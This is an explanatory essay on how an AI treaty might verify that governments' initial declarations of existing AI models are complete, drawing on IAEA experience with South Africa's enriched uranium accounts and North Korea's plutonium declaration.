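# Verifying that initial declarations of existing AI models are complete

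## What is an initial declaration, and when would one of AI models be complete?

An initial declaration is a party's list of what it already holds, submitted when a treaty or inspection agreement takes effect for it. If a country has years of activity behind it, inspectors need this baseline to measure later changes. A treaty that limited or regulated advanced AI would probably start in the same way, with each government listing the AI models that it and the firms under its jurisdiction already had. Showing that such a list leaves nothing out is much harder than checking that the items on it exist, as nuclear inspectors found in the early 1990s.

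### The nuclear baseline

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. These states have joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which requires each of them to conclude an agreement with the IAEA on accounting and inspection, or "safeguards". The template for these agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 62 requires a state to send the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material covered by the agreement. The report must describe the material as of the last day of the calendar month in which the agreement takes effect, and the state must send it within thirty days of that date. South Africa, for example, concluded its agreement on 16 September 1991, and its initial report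 gave its inventory as of 30 September.

From that report the IAEA builds a single inventory for the whole state, and most of what follows is bookkeeping on it. The state reports additions and removals, takes stock at intervals, and calculates for each accounting area how much material is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

This sum cannot detect a stock that stays outside the declared sites. Suppose that a state also holds an amount *u* in a building it never declared. The true opening and closing stocks are both larger than the declared ones by *u*, and since the sum adds one and subtracts the other, *u* cancels. In an invented example, a state declares 100 kilograms at a store, ships 30 and shows inspectors the remaining 70. The account balances whether or not another 20 kilograms are hidden across town, and it will balance next year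 too. Seals and cameras at the declared store do not help, since the hidden material was never there. Inspectors will learn of it only if the state moves some of it through a declared plant, or if they look beyond the accounts, for example at other sites or at how much the country must have produced over the years.

Under the 1972 template, INFCIRC/153, inspectors may make "ad hoc" visits to verify the initial report, and the IAEA may call for a special inspection, at further locations if necessary, when it considers the state's information inadequate. But in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995), the IAEA's director general wrote that material accountancy had proved reliable for declared material, while the system before the discovery of Iraq's undeclared programme had "limited capability to deal with completeness". He attributed this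 to practical rather than legal reasons, since the drafters of INFCIRC/153 had meant it to cover what a state should declare as well as what it did declare.

### Correctness and completeness

The two words that inspectors now use for this, "correctness" and "completeness", come from the same period. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, includes a recollection of how a group chose them in the offices of Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general. The group debated whether correctness implied completeness and decided that it did not. Correctness meant that if a state said it had something, it did. Completeness meant that the state had not diverted its declared material and had no undeclared material or activities.

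That second definition also covers diversion. A state diverts material after declaring it, so diversion has no bearing on whether the initial declaration was complete. For a baseline, the narrower sense is the useful one, in which a declaration is complete if it includes everything the party should have declared. A party that holds ten such items and truthfully declares only four has made a correct but very incomplete declaration.

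An inspector can test whether a declaration is correct by checking each item on it, but testing whether it is complete also requires looking for undeclared items elsewhere. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed that the agency must provide assurance of both. Three years later, the IAEA conceded that a system to show the absence of undeclared activities is harder to design than one to verify declared material. By then its member states had already asked it "to verify the completeness of the inventory" in South Africa. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) still offers only "credible" assurance, not absolute assurance.

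Nobody can judge whether a declaration is complete without knowing what should have been declared. The IAEA accordingly defines undeclared material as material that a state has not declared although its agreement requires it to. For uranium, the line is fairly clear. Safeguards do not apply to material in mining or ore processing, so a state that leaves its ore off the list has omitted nothing it was required to declare. The full procedures begin once the material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. A state may also ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, such as up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to decide which computer files must be declared, and it is much less obvious where to draw that line.

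### What a party would be declaring

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is physically one or more files containing a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a program sets these weights by repeatedly running the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, measuring its errors, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it used. Training the largest models requires roughly 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations or more, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

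Engineers save the weights at intervals during a long training run, partly so that they don't lose all their work if the hardware fails. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a usable model. Early checkpoints are weak, but those from the end of the run are nearly as good as the finished model.

The finished model can then be used to make other models. A firm can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, to make it better at programming or at following instructions. It can also merge the weights with those of another model, compress them to run on cheaper machines, or train a second model on the first one's outputs. All of these methods produce derivative models, often with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

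Anyone with access to the weights can also copy them like any other file. The analogy with uranium breaks down awkwardly here, because copying a file leaves nothing missing, unlike removing a kilogram of uranium from a declared store.

Partly for this reason, research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* contrasts computing equipment, which is physical and detectable, with data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job much as the nuclear inspectors did. A verifier has to show that the declared (self-reported) uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. But the accounting they propose covers computing that uses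 thousands of chips for months. A model that was trained before the treaty began and is now stored on a disk uses no chips, so it would not show up in accounts of current chip use until somebody ran it.

### Where to draw the line

The closest thing to a detailed rule on which models to list comes from domestic regulation. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments keep national registers of the most capable models, which raised the question of what counts as one model. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which at publication was a family of eight models whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude. By 2024, at least fifty models could be called GPT-3.

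Their answer borrows from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer register medicines together if they share an active ingredient and differ only in strength. A developer could likewise file one entry for a family of models, described by its most capable member on each measurable dimension. To keep trivial models out, McKernon and colleagues suggested thresholds, any one of which would trigger registration:

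- 10²⁶ operations of training compute
- 10¹⁴ tokens (words or fragments of words) of training data
- 10¹² active parameters, meaning weights that the model uses at any one step
- 10²³ operations, for models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyberattack

This design is reasonable for a regulator who wants a light register of new products, but it would make a poor baseline for a treaty. The paper deliberately sets its example figures to exclude every model deployed before January 2024, whereas a baseline is meant to cover existing models. (Whether a treaty should then exempt older models from some of its rules is a separate choice.) The paper also proposes that firms register a model only when they are about to deploy it to the public. It accepts that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if someone steals the weights, but argues that registration during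 development would demand far more of both governments and firms.

A list that starts at public release would miss models that matter. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that researchers at each firm had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". Both firms therefore had models that the public could not use and that were good enough to help find such weaknesses. This is not in itself a sign of concealment, since the firms told the US government promptly and every developer has to test a model before selling it. But an outsider's baseline drawn from product announcements would have omitted these models.

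Developers can also release a model in stages. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. A treaty that required parties to declare "released" models would need to specify whether the broad release or the limited one counts.

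### One firm, counted six ways

A hypothetical example shows how much the total depends on the definition. A firm has trained one base model (a model trained from scratch, before any fine-tuning) with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It saved forty checkpoints at even intervals during the run, then saved the finished weights as a forty-first. It later made twelve fine-tuned versions, and it keeps all these files in each of three data centres.

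| What the treaty lists | How the firm's holdings add up | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Model families | one family | 1 |
| Finished models | base model + 12 fine-tuned versions | 13 |
| Base model and checkpoints above 10²⁶ operations | base model + the last 20 checkpoints | 21 |
| The same, with derivative models | 21 + 12 fine-tuned versions | 33 |
| Every distinct set of weights | base model + 40 checkpoints + 12 fine-tuned versions | 53 |
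| Every stored copy | 53 × 3 data centres | 159 |

The firm could submit a list with one entry or 159, and either could be complete. Even these figures depend on conventions. The increase from 21 to 33 assumes that a fine-tuned version inherits its base model's compute. If the rule counted only the operations spent on fine-tuning, probably none of the twelve fine-tuned versions would reach the threshold. The example also ignores the checkpoints that the firm would have saved during each fine-tuning run, and any compressed versions.

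The last row is the least stable. A data centre that serves a popular model loads the weights into the memory of many groups of chips, and the number of groups changes with demand. If each of those counts as a copy, the declaration is out of date within the hour. A snapshot date like the one in paragraph 62 would at least fix which moment the list describes. A treaty could also cover only copies in long-term storage, but it would then have to define long-term storage.

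A definition that produces a short list lets a firm legitimately leave things out. Under the family rule, the firm could make a thirteenth version that was unusually good at breaking into computer networks without having to add a line to the declaration. A definition that produces a longer list would cover that version, but the firm may be unable to complete the list, because engineers make and forget checkpoints all the time. I suspect a workable compromise would be to require a line for every distinct set of weights above some threshold, with the storage sites named for each, though no definition removes the trade-off.

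### Three ways to leave something out

Suppose the treaty requires a declaration to cover models, derivatives and copies. The invented firm can fail to meet this requirement in three different ways.

It may have an **undeclared model**, a second base model that was trained separately and appears nowhere on the list. The other parties do not know that the model exists or what it can do. This is the closest equivalent to a hidden stock of uranium, and the only one of the three that must have required its own large training run.

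It may have an **undeclared derivative** of a declared model, such as that thirteenth version. The other parties know about the base model and may have tested it, but their results may not hold for the derivative, because further training can add skills or remove safeguards.

Or it may have an **undeclared copy**, in a fourth data centre or on a drive in a safe. The copy can do nothing that the declared model cannot, so it might hardly matter under a treaty that only required information. It would matter a great deal if the treaty required parties to delete or lock away certain models, because one surviving copy would defeat the purpose of deleting the others.

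Unlisted checkpoints are hard to classify under this scheme. A checkpoint from the last days of training is, for most practical purposes, a copy of the finished model. A checkpoint from the middle of the run is a weaker model, but if the firm resumes training from it on different data, the result is an undeclared derivative.

Any of these omissions could occur without the government that signs the declaration lying. A firm might conceal a model from its own government, or a laboratory might lose track of a backup. The government would then submit an incomplete list in good faith, even if every entry on it was correct.

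## How did inspectors check South Africa's initial inventory?

From 1978 to 1989 South Africa produced highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains 20% or more of the isotope uranium-235, at a plant outside international inspection. It built six nuclear bombs from this material, dismantled them, and only then accepted IAEA safeguards. VERTIC (2021), a London group that works on treaty verification, describes the case as the only practical attempt to verify how much bomb material an enrichment programme had made outside safeguards. The case is the closest precedent for an AI treaty's baseline, because inspectors had to check a list of existing holdings against years of production that no outsider had watched.

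### From initial report to disclosure

The HEU came from the Y Plant, a pilot plant near Pretoria owned by the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC). The AEC shut it down on 1 February 1990, and later that month President F. W. de Klerk gave written orders to dismantle the weapons. Armscor, the state arms company, melted down the uranium cores and returned the metal to the AEC. According to Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC and chaired the committee that ran the dismantling, the last of the metal went back during the night of 5 to 6 September 1991. The safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September, and South Africa submitted its initial report on 30 October.

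Demetrius Perricos, one of the lead inspectors, recalls in PNNL's *South Africa* that the bomb material was by then a set of ingots in a safe. The South Africans presented it as part of the initial inventory of some hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium, and did not mention that it had been bomb material. Inspectors could weigh and analyse the ingots, but they had to work out how much highly enriched uranium (HEU) the plant had ever made to find out whether there should have been more.

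A team of senior IAEA safeguards staff met South African officials five times between December 1991 and August 1992. The team reported its first findings that September in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). It had found no evidence that the inventory of material or the list of facilities was incomplete. It did report an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 accounts of the Y Plant, and another at a larger plant that made low-enriched uranium for power stations. It suggested that poor measurement might explain both.

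The weapons programme was still secret, but the team had already visited two of its sites. One was Building 5000 at the Pelindaba nuclear centre. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, writes in a chapter of Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014) that scientists had done experiments there for the first bomb. In 1992 officials described it to the inspectors as the abandoned facility of a disbanded reactor group. The other site was in the Kalahari Desert, where the team asked to see a metal building about twenty metres wide with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Their hosts said the Air Force used it as a store and workshop. The team took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never tested a nuclear device there, but it had prepared to. Stumpf says that in 1987 the South Africans put up a shed over one of the two test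 shafts.

Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to reveal any of this. He says the treaty applies only from the day a state joins, and that the IAEA's instructions on completeness covered nuclear material and facilities, not projects that had already ended. He has an obvious interest in that reading, but the form of an initial report supports it, because it has no column for what the material used to be. So the 1992 finding about the inventory could be correct even though, as Jodi Lieberman writes in another chapter of Sokolski's volume, AEC employees had instructions to lie to inspectors about undeclared facilities.

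Perricos says the quantity of HEU would have revealed the programme even if the government had not confessed. South Africa could not have needed so much just to fuel its research reactor, and he thinks the IAEA would have had to say so. He was speaking with hindsight, though, and the 1992 report contains no hint of such a suspicion.

De Klerk told Parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. Officials had finished destroying the programme's papers the day before. Lieberman puts the number at more than 12,000. The IAEA then brought in nuclear weapons experts, visited the former weapons sites between April and August, and published its second set of findings in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The team now thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of HEU the Y Plant could have produced was consistent with the amount in the initial report.

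Work on the details continued long after that. Heinonen describes a store holding tens of thousands of waste drums, which technicians had to open and scan one by one, and says that the clean-up and re-measurement took well over a decade. The IAEA gave South Africa its "broader conclusion", the annual statement that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only after this work. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Belfer Center's online summary of Heinonen's chapter, dates this to the statement for 2010. The printed chapter gives 2011 at the beginning and 2010 at the end. Either date is about nineteen years after the initial report.

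### The uranium-235 balance

An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, of which 0.711% is uranium-235, and splits it into a small enriched stream and a much larger depleted one, called the tails. The process neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. Over the life of the plant, therefore:

uranium-235 in the products = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in the tails − losses

If the right-hand side is much larger than the amount in the declared products, some HEU may be missing. The AEC had measured its HEU precisely, but it considered the tails almost worthless. *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1993) reports that the AEC had neither weighed the tails accurately nor accurately measured their uranium-235 content. The tails went into about 600 cylinders in layers, typically five or six per cylinder, and their uranium-235 content varied between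 0.2% and 0.6% over the years. Stumpf gives a lower count, "more than 270" cylinders, and adds that the AEC had not mixed the contents to make them uniform. A sample might therefore not represent the rest of its cylinder.

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council in the United States, tried to work out from the outside how much this mattered. The AEC had published an average tails assay of 0.00456 (0.456%), with a standard deviation of 0.00071. The true value should lie within two standard deviations of the estimate about 95% of the time. Cochran also had a figure for the total weight of the tails, 370,643 kilograms, from sources he does not name. Multiplying these gives the uncertainty in the uranium-235:

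2 × 370,643 kg × 0.00071 = 526 kg

The AEC had published the same figure, 526 kilograms, for the uncertainty in its HEU, so practically all of that uncertainty came from the tails.

| Quantity | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Left in the tails (370,643 kg at 0.456%) | about 1,690 kg |
| In the HEU that South Africa declared (Cochran's estimate) | 643–660 kg |
| Apparent discrepancy (Cochran's estimate) | 88–105 kg |
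| Uncertainty at two standard deviations | 526 kg |

The uncertainty was about four-fifths of the declared stock. Each South African bomb contained about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, including a little under 50 kilograms of uranium-235. On these figures, the government could have hidden enough for ten more bombs without creating a statistically significant gap in the balance.

The AEC said that the 526 kilograms was more than five times the actual discrepancy, which puts the discrepancy below 105 kilograms. Cochran's lower bound of 88 kilograms is less certain. He reasoned that the AEC would have said six times if the ratio had been over six, and he concedes that the true figure could be lower. The discrepancy was worrying because South Africa had declared less HEU than the calculation implied. Cochran put it at about two bombs' worth, allowing up to 60 kilograms of 90% enriched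 uranium per bomb.

A very small error in the measured uranium-235 content of the tails would account for the discrepancy. A hundred kilograms of uranium-235 spread through 370,643 kilograms of tails is 0.027% of the total. If the tails had averaged 0.483% uranium-235 instead of 0.456%, there would have been no discrepancy. The AEC said the missing uranium-235 was "in the tails". Cochran replied that a better measurement could just as easily widen the gap as close it, and he urged the IAEA or the United States to accept South Africa's offer to let them make one.

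By the time he wrote in October 1993, the IAEA had announced a "substantial reduction" in the discrepancy. It credited four further visits, during which the team reviewed particular periods of operation and shutdown again with AEC staff. It gave no figures for the discrepancy before or after the reduction.

Later estimates fit reasonably well with Cochran's. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) puts the Y Plant's total output at about 990 kilograms of HEU with an average enrichment of 68%. Cochran expressed his estimate of 731 kilograms as if all the HEU had been 90% enriched, so the two are easier to compare by uranium-235 content, which is 677 kilograms for Albright and roughly 650 for Cochran. This comparison slightly overstates the agreement, because Cochran was estimating the stock on hand, while Albright's total includes 169 kilograms of HEU that the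 AEC had already blended into power-station fuel. Albright's estimate is also not an independent check on the declaration, since he relied on information about South Africa's stocks in the early 1990s.

### Rebuilding the plant's output

Because the balance was so weak, the IAEA needed another way to estimate production. PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa* identifies the analyst responsible only as "Rich". He considered a uranium-235 balance unworkable because almost all the material was in the tails. He instead estimated how much HEU the plant could reasonably have made, given how its operators had run it over fifteen years.

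The Y Plant was a long chain of stages, each of which slightly raised the share of uranium-235. Its output in any month depended on how many stages were working, how well they separated the isotopes, and how long they ran. The IAEA had records on all of these factors, including which stages were available and the plant's operating settings, as well as registers of the uranium that went in and came out. The team checked a random selection of these records for consistency, then looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated.

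It also asked for the plant's electricity consumption. Driving the gas through every stage takes electricity, so a month with high consumption but hardly any recorded product would need explaining. But the electricity data went back only to 1980. The AEC had withdrawn its first HEU in January 1978 and had enough for a bomb by the second half of 1979, so inspectors could not use this data to check the material for the first device.

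The next step was to subtract losses, which were unusual at the Y Plant because it ran on a mixture of uranium hexafluoride and hydrogen. In August 1979 the two gases reacted on a large scale and stopped the plant, and the AEC withdrew no more HEU until July 1981. The IAEA also mentions chemical losses peculiar to this gas mixture and the plant's materials, which an outsider could not have looked up in a textbook. Inspectors no longer expect to find material in the store once they accept it as lost, so a state with something to hide would have good reason to exaggerate its losses.

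For this part Rich depended on the plant's operators, who had learned by experience how it behaved, and on the scientists who had worked on its chemical problems. The AEC let him talk to both, and he says that without that cooperation "we would've had no chance". Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos also stress in their account of the inspections how much they relied on South African help to get access to closed plants and operating archives.

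Rich gave his own estimate before he learned what South Africa had declared, which is probably the most reassuring detail in the case. An analyst who knows the expected answer is tempted to stop looking for mistakes once the total comes close to it, and someone could have adjusted the many uncertain losses to make the numbers fit. But Rich's estimate still depended on South Africa, because he used the AEC's logbooks and its staff's explanations. He also does not say in his account how close the two figures were.

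Two published histories disagree about how long the AEC used the Y Plant to make low-enriched fuel for power stations in 1986. Cochran says about eleven months, whereas Stumpf says seven, from June to December. On Cochran's figures, the plant averaged about 8 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a month when it was making HEU, so four extra months of HEU production would have yielded about 32 kilograms, or half a bomb's worth. Someone with the plant's daily logs could settle the question in an afternoon, but it might never be settled without them.

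### Were the records genuine?

The check now depended on the logbooks, which a government hiding HEU could have rewritten. Perricos says this was the first time the IAEA had checked the authenticity of such records. The South Africans would not let the originals leave the country, but they let the inspectors take some samples. The IAEA gave these to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the pages from the ink and paper. All of the agencies reached the same result, and the dates were right.

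Fetter (1993) explains in *Nuclear Archaeology* how laboratories can detect a forged logbook. The composition of paper fibres and ink changes over time, so an examiner can compare a logbook with other documents from the same period. The examiner can also compare signatures. To fool the laboratories, a forger in 1991 would have needed enough old paper and ink to rewrite years of daily entries.

Rich had never doubted the records. As he worked through them with a hand calculator, he had begun to recognise the habits of individual clerks, and he didn't think anybody could fake that. His judgement was subjective but sensible. A forger would have had to invent several clerks' habits and maintain them through fifteen years of entries, while also keeping the records of uranium, electricity and shutdowns consistent with one another.

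Dating the ink shows when somebody wrote an entry, but not whether the entry was true. Fetter notes that authentic records can still be inaccurate, whether by accident or on purpose. The test also cannot reveal a second set of books that nobody handed over. A long-running deception is less likely in this case because the AEC kept the records for its own use. It drew up material balances for its management board alongside the financial audits, with particular attention to the HEU. South Africa also had no serious plans to join the treaty for most of the plant's life, so its clerks had little reason to write with inspectors in mind.

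The records survived largely by luck. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s and, as the IAEA put it, "fortunately, had not been destroyed". If the AEC had discarded its records after five years, by September 1991 it would have had none from before September 1986. The inspectors would have had records for only the last three years of HEU production, with the first eight and a half missing.

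### What the records did not cover

The AEC had tracked HEU closely because it was valuable. But neither the AEC nor Armscor had kept any record of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme, because they considered it ordinary metal of little nuclear or financial value. Inspectors could measure the uranium that was returned, but had no record of the amount supplied to compare it with. The IAEA could say only that nothing suggested that "substantial amounts" were unaccounted for. This gap did not matter much in itself, since nobody can make a bomb core from natural or depleted uranium. But it shows that people keep good records of what they value at the time, which may not be what inspectors need to know about years later.

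The AEC refused to show the inspectors the shipping documents for its uranium imports because it wanted to protect the identity of its suppliers. It had imported natural uranium to feed the Y Plant until 1979, and low-enriched uranium for power-station fuel in 1981. Without the documents, the inspectors had to rely on the AEC's word for part of the feed side of the account. The low-enriched imports were more sensitive, because a plant that starts with partly enriched uranium can make more HEU with the same effort. The team analysed samples and found no evidence that the AEC had used this material as feed.

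Officials had destroyed most of the weapons program's technical documents before the disclosure, but they had kept the dismantling records for the HEU parts, which the IAEA team could match against the AEC's accounts. They had also kept log books of the numbered components in each completed weapon. Perricos and a colleague who could read Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault cross-checking these papers. The IAEA then recommended keeping the archive for three months in case of further questions, then destroying it. Perricos remembers filling trucks with paper and burning it in the desert.

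Burning the records made sense, since anyone who had them could have used them to build the bombs again, but it also means that nobody can repeat the check. Perricos's notes went into a safe at the IAEA, and he no longer knows what happened to them. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, lists "Do not destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible" first among his six lessons from those countries. He thinks accounting for South Africa's nuclear material was complicated but well within the IAEA's abilities. He says the agency was not able to verify the history of the weapons themselves, particularly as South Africa had already destroyed most of the records.

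### Did South Africa leave any HEU out?

Heinonen writes that the IAEA reached its 1993 conclusion by tallying "prior unreported amounts" of HEU from the weapons programme. Readers could easily take this phrase to mean that South Africa had left the bomb material off its initial report and added it only after de Klerk's speech. If so, the IAEA's first finding would have been badly wrong.

South Africa included the HEU from its weapons in its initial inventory but did not disclose what it had used the material for. The IAEA's 1993 report states that the team audited the records of transfers between the AEC and Armscor, and concluded that all the HEU supplied for weapons had returned to the AEC and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect. The IAEA report also compares the plant's possible output with the amounts "declared in the initial report", not with a later, larger total. Perricos's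 memory of the ingots in the safe also suggests that South Africa had declared the material.

South Africa's first declaration did leave out some HEU. Albright reports that in 1991 South Africa gave the Y Plant's total output as about 921 kilograms. His own total is some 70 kilograms higher, because the AEC continued to recover, identify and measure HEU after the plant closed. Much of this additional HEU was in scrap, powders, used filters and the cold traps that had caught stray gas. Its average enrichment was about 42%, so it contained only around 30 kilograms of uranium-235, and some of it was probably not worth recovering. Work on the waste drums then added what Albright describes as a relatively small further amount.

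Under the strict definition of completeness, the initial declaration omitted about 7% of the HEU that the plant had made. There is no sign that anyone meant to conceal this material. The AEC did not know exactly what was in its own pipes and drums when it had to list their contents, and the IAEA seems to have treated the later additions as corrections. That was surely right, since treating every late discovery as cheating would give states a reason to stop looking for material they had missed.

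### How much does "consistent with" mean?

In 1993, the IAEA said it was reasonable to conclude that the amount of HEU South Africa had declared was consistent with what the plant could have produced, and that the uranium-235 in the plant's products and tails was consistent with the feed. It did not say that South Africa had declared all its HEU. Two figures are consistent if the difference between them is no larger than the errors in measuring them. If those errors are large, the same evidence is also consistent with a declaration that leaves out several bombs' worth of HEU.

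The AEC's published 526 kilograms gives a rough idea of the margin for the balance, but nobody outside has a figure for Rich's reconstruction, which carried more weight. The IAEA can release details of a state's inventory only with the consent of that state or of its own Board of Governors, and Heinonen notes that it has never made South Africa's accounts public, partly for security reasons. Outsiders are therefore taking the IAEA's word that the margin was acceptably small.

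Lieberman finds this unsatisfactory. She points out that South Africa had lied to inspectors, had dismantled the plant's high-enrichment section before they arrived, and had destroyed thousands of documents. The staff who explained the records had signed secrecy agreements and might have feared losing their retirement money. She wonders whether the careless treatment of the tails was a ruse to create just enough doubt for the accounts to pass. American officials also disagreed about the declaration at the time. In 1992 the State Department's intelligence analysts disputed the CIA's doubts, arguing that the evidence was ambiguous and did not yet give reason to think cheating was the more likely explanation.

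The ruse seems unlikely, because the AEC would have had to start neglecting its tails in the 1970s to prepare for inspections it had no plans to accept, and poor accounting was common elsewhere. The United States cannot account for almost six tonnes of its bomb material, as Charles Ferguson notes in the same volume, and US officials mostly blame rushed production and bad measurements. But Lieberman's objection still holds in part, because an inspector cannot easily tell careless records from deliberately vague ones, and in either case a small hidden stock could fit within the margin of error.

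To offset this, South Africa gave the IAEA a standing invitation to go anywhere at any time, "within reason". Perricos regards access as the most important thing. Such an invitation cannot reduce the error in an old measurement, but it makes hiding something riskier, because inspectors can follow up a tip years later. No hidden South African HEU came to light in the two decades between the disclosure and Heinonen's chapter, which is also some evidence that the declaration was complete.

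### Evidence outside the paperwork

The inspected party supplies both the records and the interviews. In the year of the IAEA's second report, Fetter proposed also looking for physical traces of past production, an approach he called "nuclear archaeology". He described two methods in detail.

One method is for reactors that make plutonium. The neutrons that create plutonium in the fuel also strike the permanent parts of the reactor and turn a few atoms of calcium or nickel into long-lived radioactive forms. The more neutrons a part has absorbed, the more of these atoms it contains. An inspector could take samples from several places in the core, estimate the total number of neutrons, and then estimate how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10% if inspectors also had good information on the reactor's design and operation. The method does not show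 whether the neutrons went into making plutonium or something else, such as tritium, so inspectors would still have to rely on the declaration for that.

Fetter's other method applies directly to the South African problem because it uses the tails. Natural uranium contains a trace of a third isotope, uranium-234, which is lighter than uranium-235 and so separates more readily. A plant making HEU has a longer chain of enrichment stages than one making low-enriched reactor fuel and removes more of the uranium-234, so the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in its tails is 10 to 12% higher. An inspector could use this difference to catch a state that had made HEU but claimed to have made only fuel. Fetter thought that with access to all the tails, it might even be possible to work out the total amounts of HEU and fuel produced.

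The uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10% between samples, which is about the size of the effect the method relies on. An inspector would therefore need to know something about the original feed, but the AEC would not name some of South Africa's suppliers.

Inspectors have also become better at using records and physical traces together. Heinonen describes how the IAEA began to compare each step of a production chain with the next step and with its by-products. For example, a plant makes uranium metal by heating a uranium compound with calcium or magnesium, which leaves ash and slag. The amount of slag, and of calcium or magnesium in the waste, should be consistent with the amount of metal in the accounts. To hide some of the metal, a state would have to falsify the figures for both the metal and the waste, and make the actual waste match.

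The South African inspectors were fortunate to work from paper records, on which changes leave marks and ink can be dated. Fetter also warned that most of the countries that might have to make such declarations next probably kept their operating histories in computer files, which someone could alter easily and without detection.

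## What happened when records or cooperation were missing?

In South Africa, inspectors had the plant's logbooks and a government that let them in. In North Korea, Iraq and Syria they lacked at least one of these, and in each country they either found the initial declaration wrong or could not confirm it. North Korea handed over samples that contradicted its own account, then stopped inspectors from investigating the discrepancy. Iraq destroyed weapons in secret and later could not show that they were gone. Syria gave up the large stockpile it had declared, but inspectors found other weapons after its government fell.

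### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report on 4 May 1992, after its safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April. It declared a nearly finished plant at Nyongbyon, called the Radiochemical Laboratory, for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. It said it had run the plant only once, in 1990, and had extracted a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods from its experimental reactor. When Blix, the IAEA's director general, visited that May, his hosts also told him about a few grams of plutonium from an experiment in 1975–77. He asked whether they had run a pilot plant in between, and they said they had gone straight from the experiment to building the Radiochemical Laboratory.

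Inspectors could test this account because the proportions of plutonium isotopes in reactor fuel depend on the fuel's neutron exposure. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor longer, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and plutonium-241. To extract the plutonium, workers dissolve the fuel in acid and separate the solution into a plutonium product and radioactive waste. A little plutonium always stays in the waste. Because the isotopes behave alike chemically, the plutonium in the waste and in the product should have the same isotope proportions if both came from the same fuel.

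Analysts can also estimate when a batch of plutonium was made. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Extraction removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so finding several ages would mean the plutonium was extracted in several campaigns.

Inspectors sampled both the plutonium product and the waste, and by July 1992 they could see that the results conflicted. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match what North Korea had said about the fuel's time in the reactor, and the product and the waste did not match each other. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the product and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" and said there should be two more gloves: some undeclared waste to go with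 the declared plutonium, and some undeclared plutonium to go with the declared waste. The analyses also suggested that there had been several campaigns, not one.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, because the proportions of isotopes are the same in a gram as in ten kilograms. Blix could say only that the undeclared plutonium might amount to grams or to kilograms. A few grams would be of little military use, but several kilograms could make a bomb.

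Inspectors looked for the waste from plutonium extraction because it was a better guide to quantity. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that extracting each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Five kilograms would therefore leave about 1,000 cubic metres, which a state could keep only in a proper waste store.

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials into a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. They saw a single storey containing some military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower storey, built like a waste store and now hidden by landscaping. Pictures from that autumn showed a second site being buried under earth, with its road erased and trees and shrubs planted on top. Its layout closely resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the IAEA already knew. According to the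 United Nations, the pictures came from the United States.

North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place, saying that both were military sites and objecting to the IAEA's use of information from a third party. The second objection had some merit, because the United States was an adversary with its own reasons to accuse North Korea. But inspectors had already found the mismatch in samples that North Korea itself had provided, and they used the pictures only to decide where to look for an explanation.

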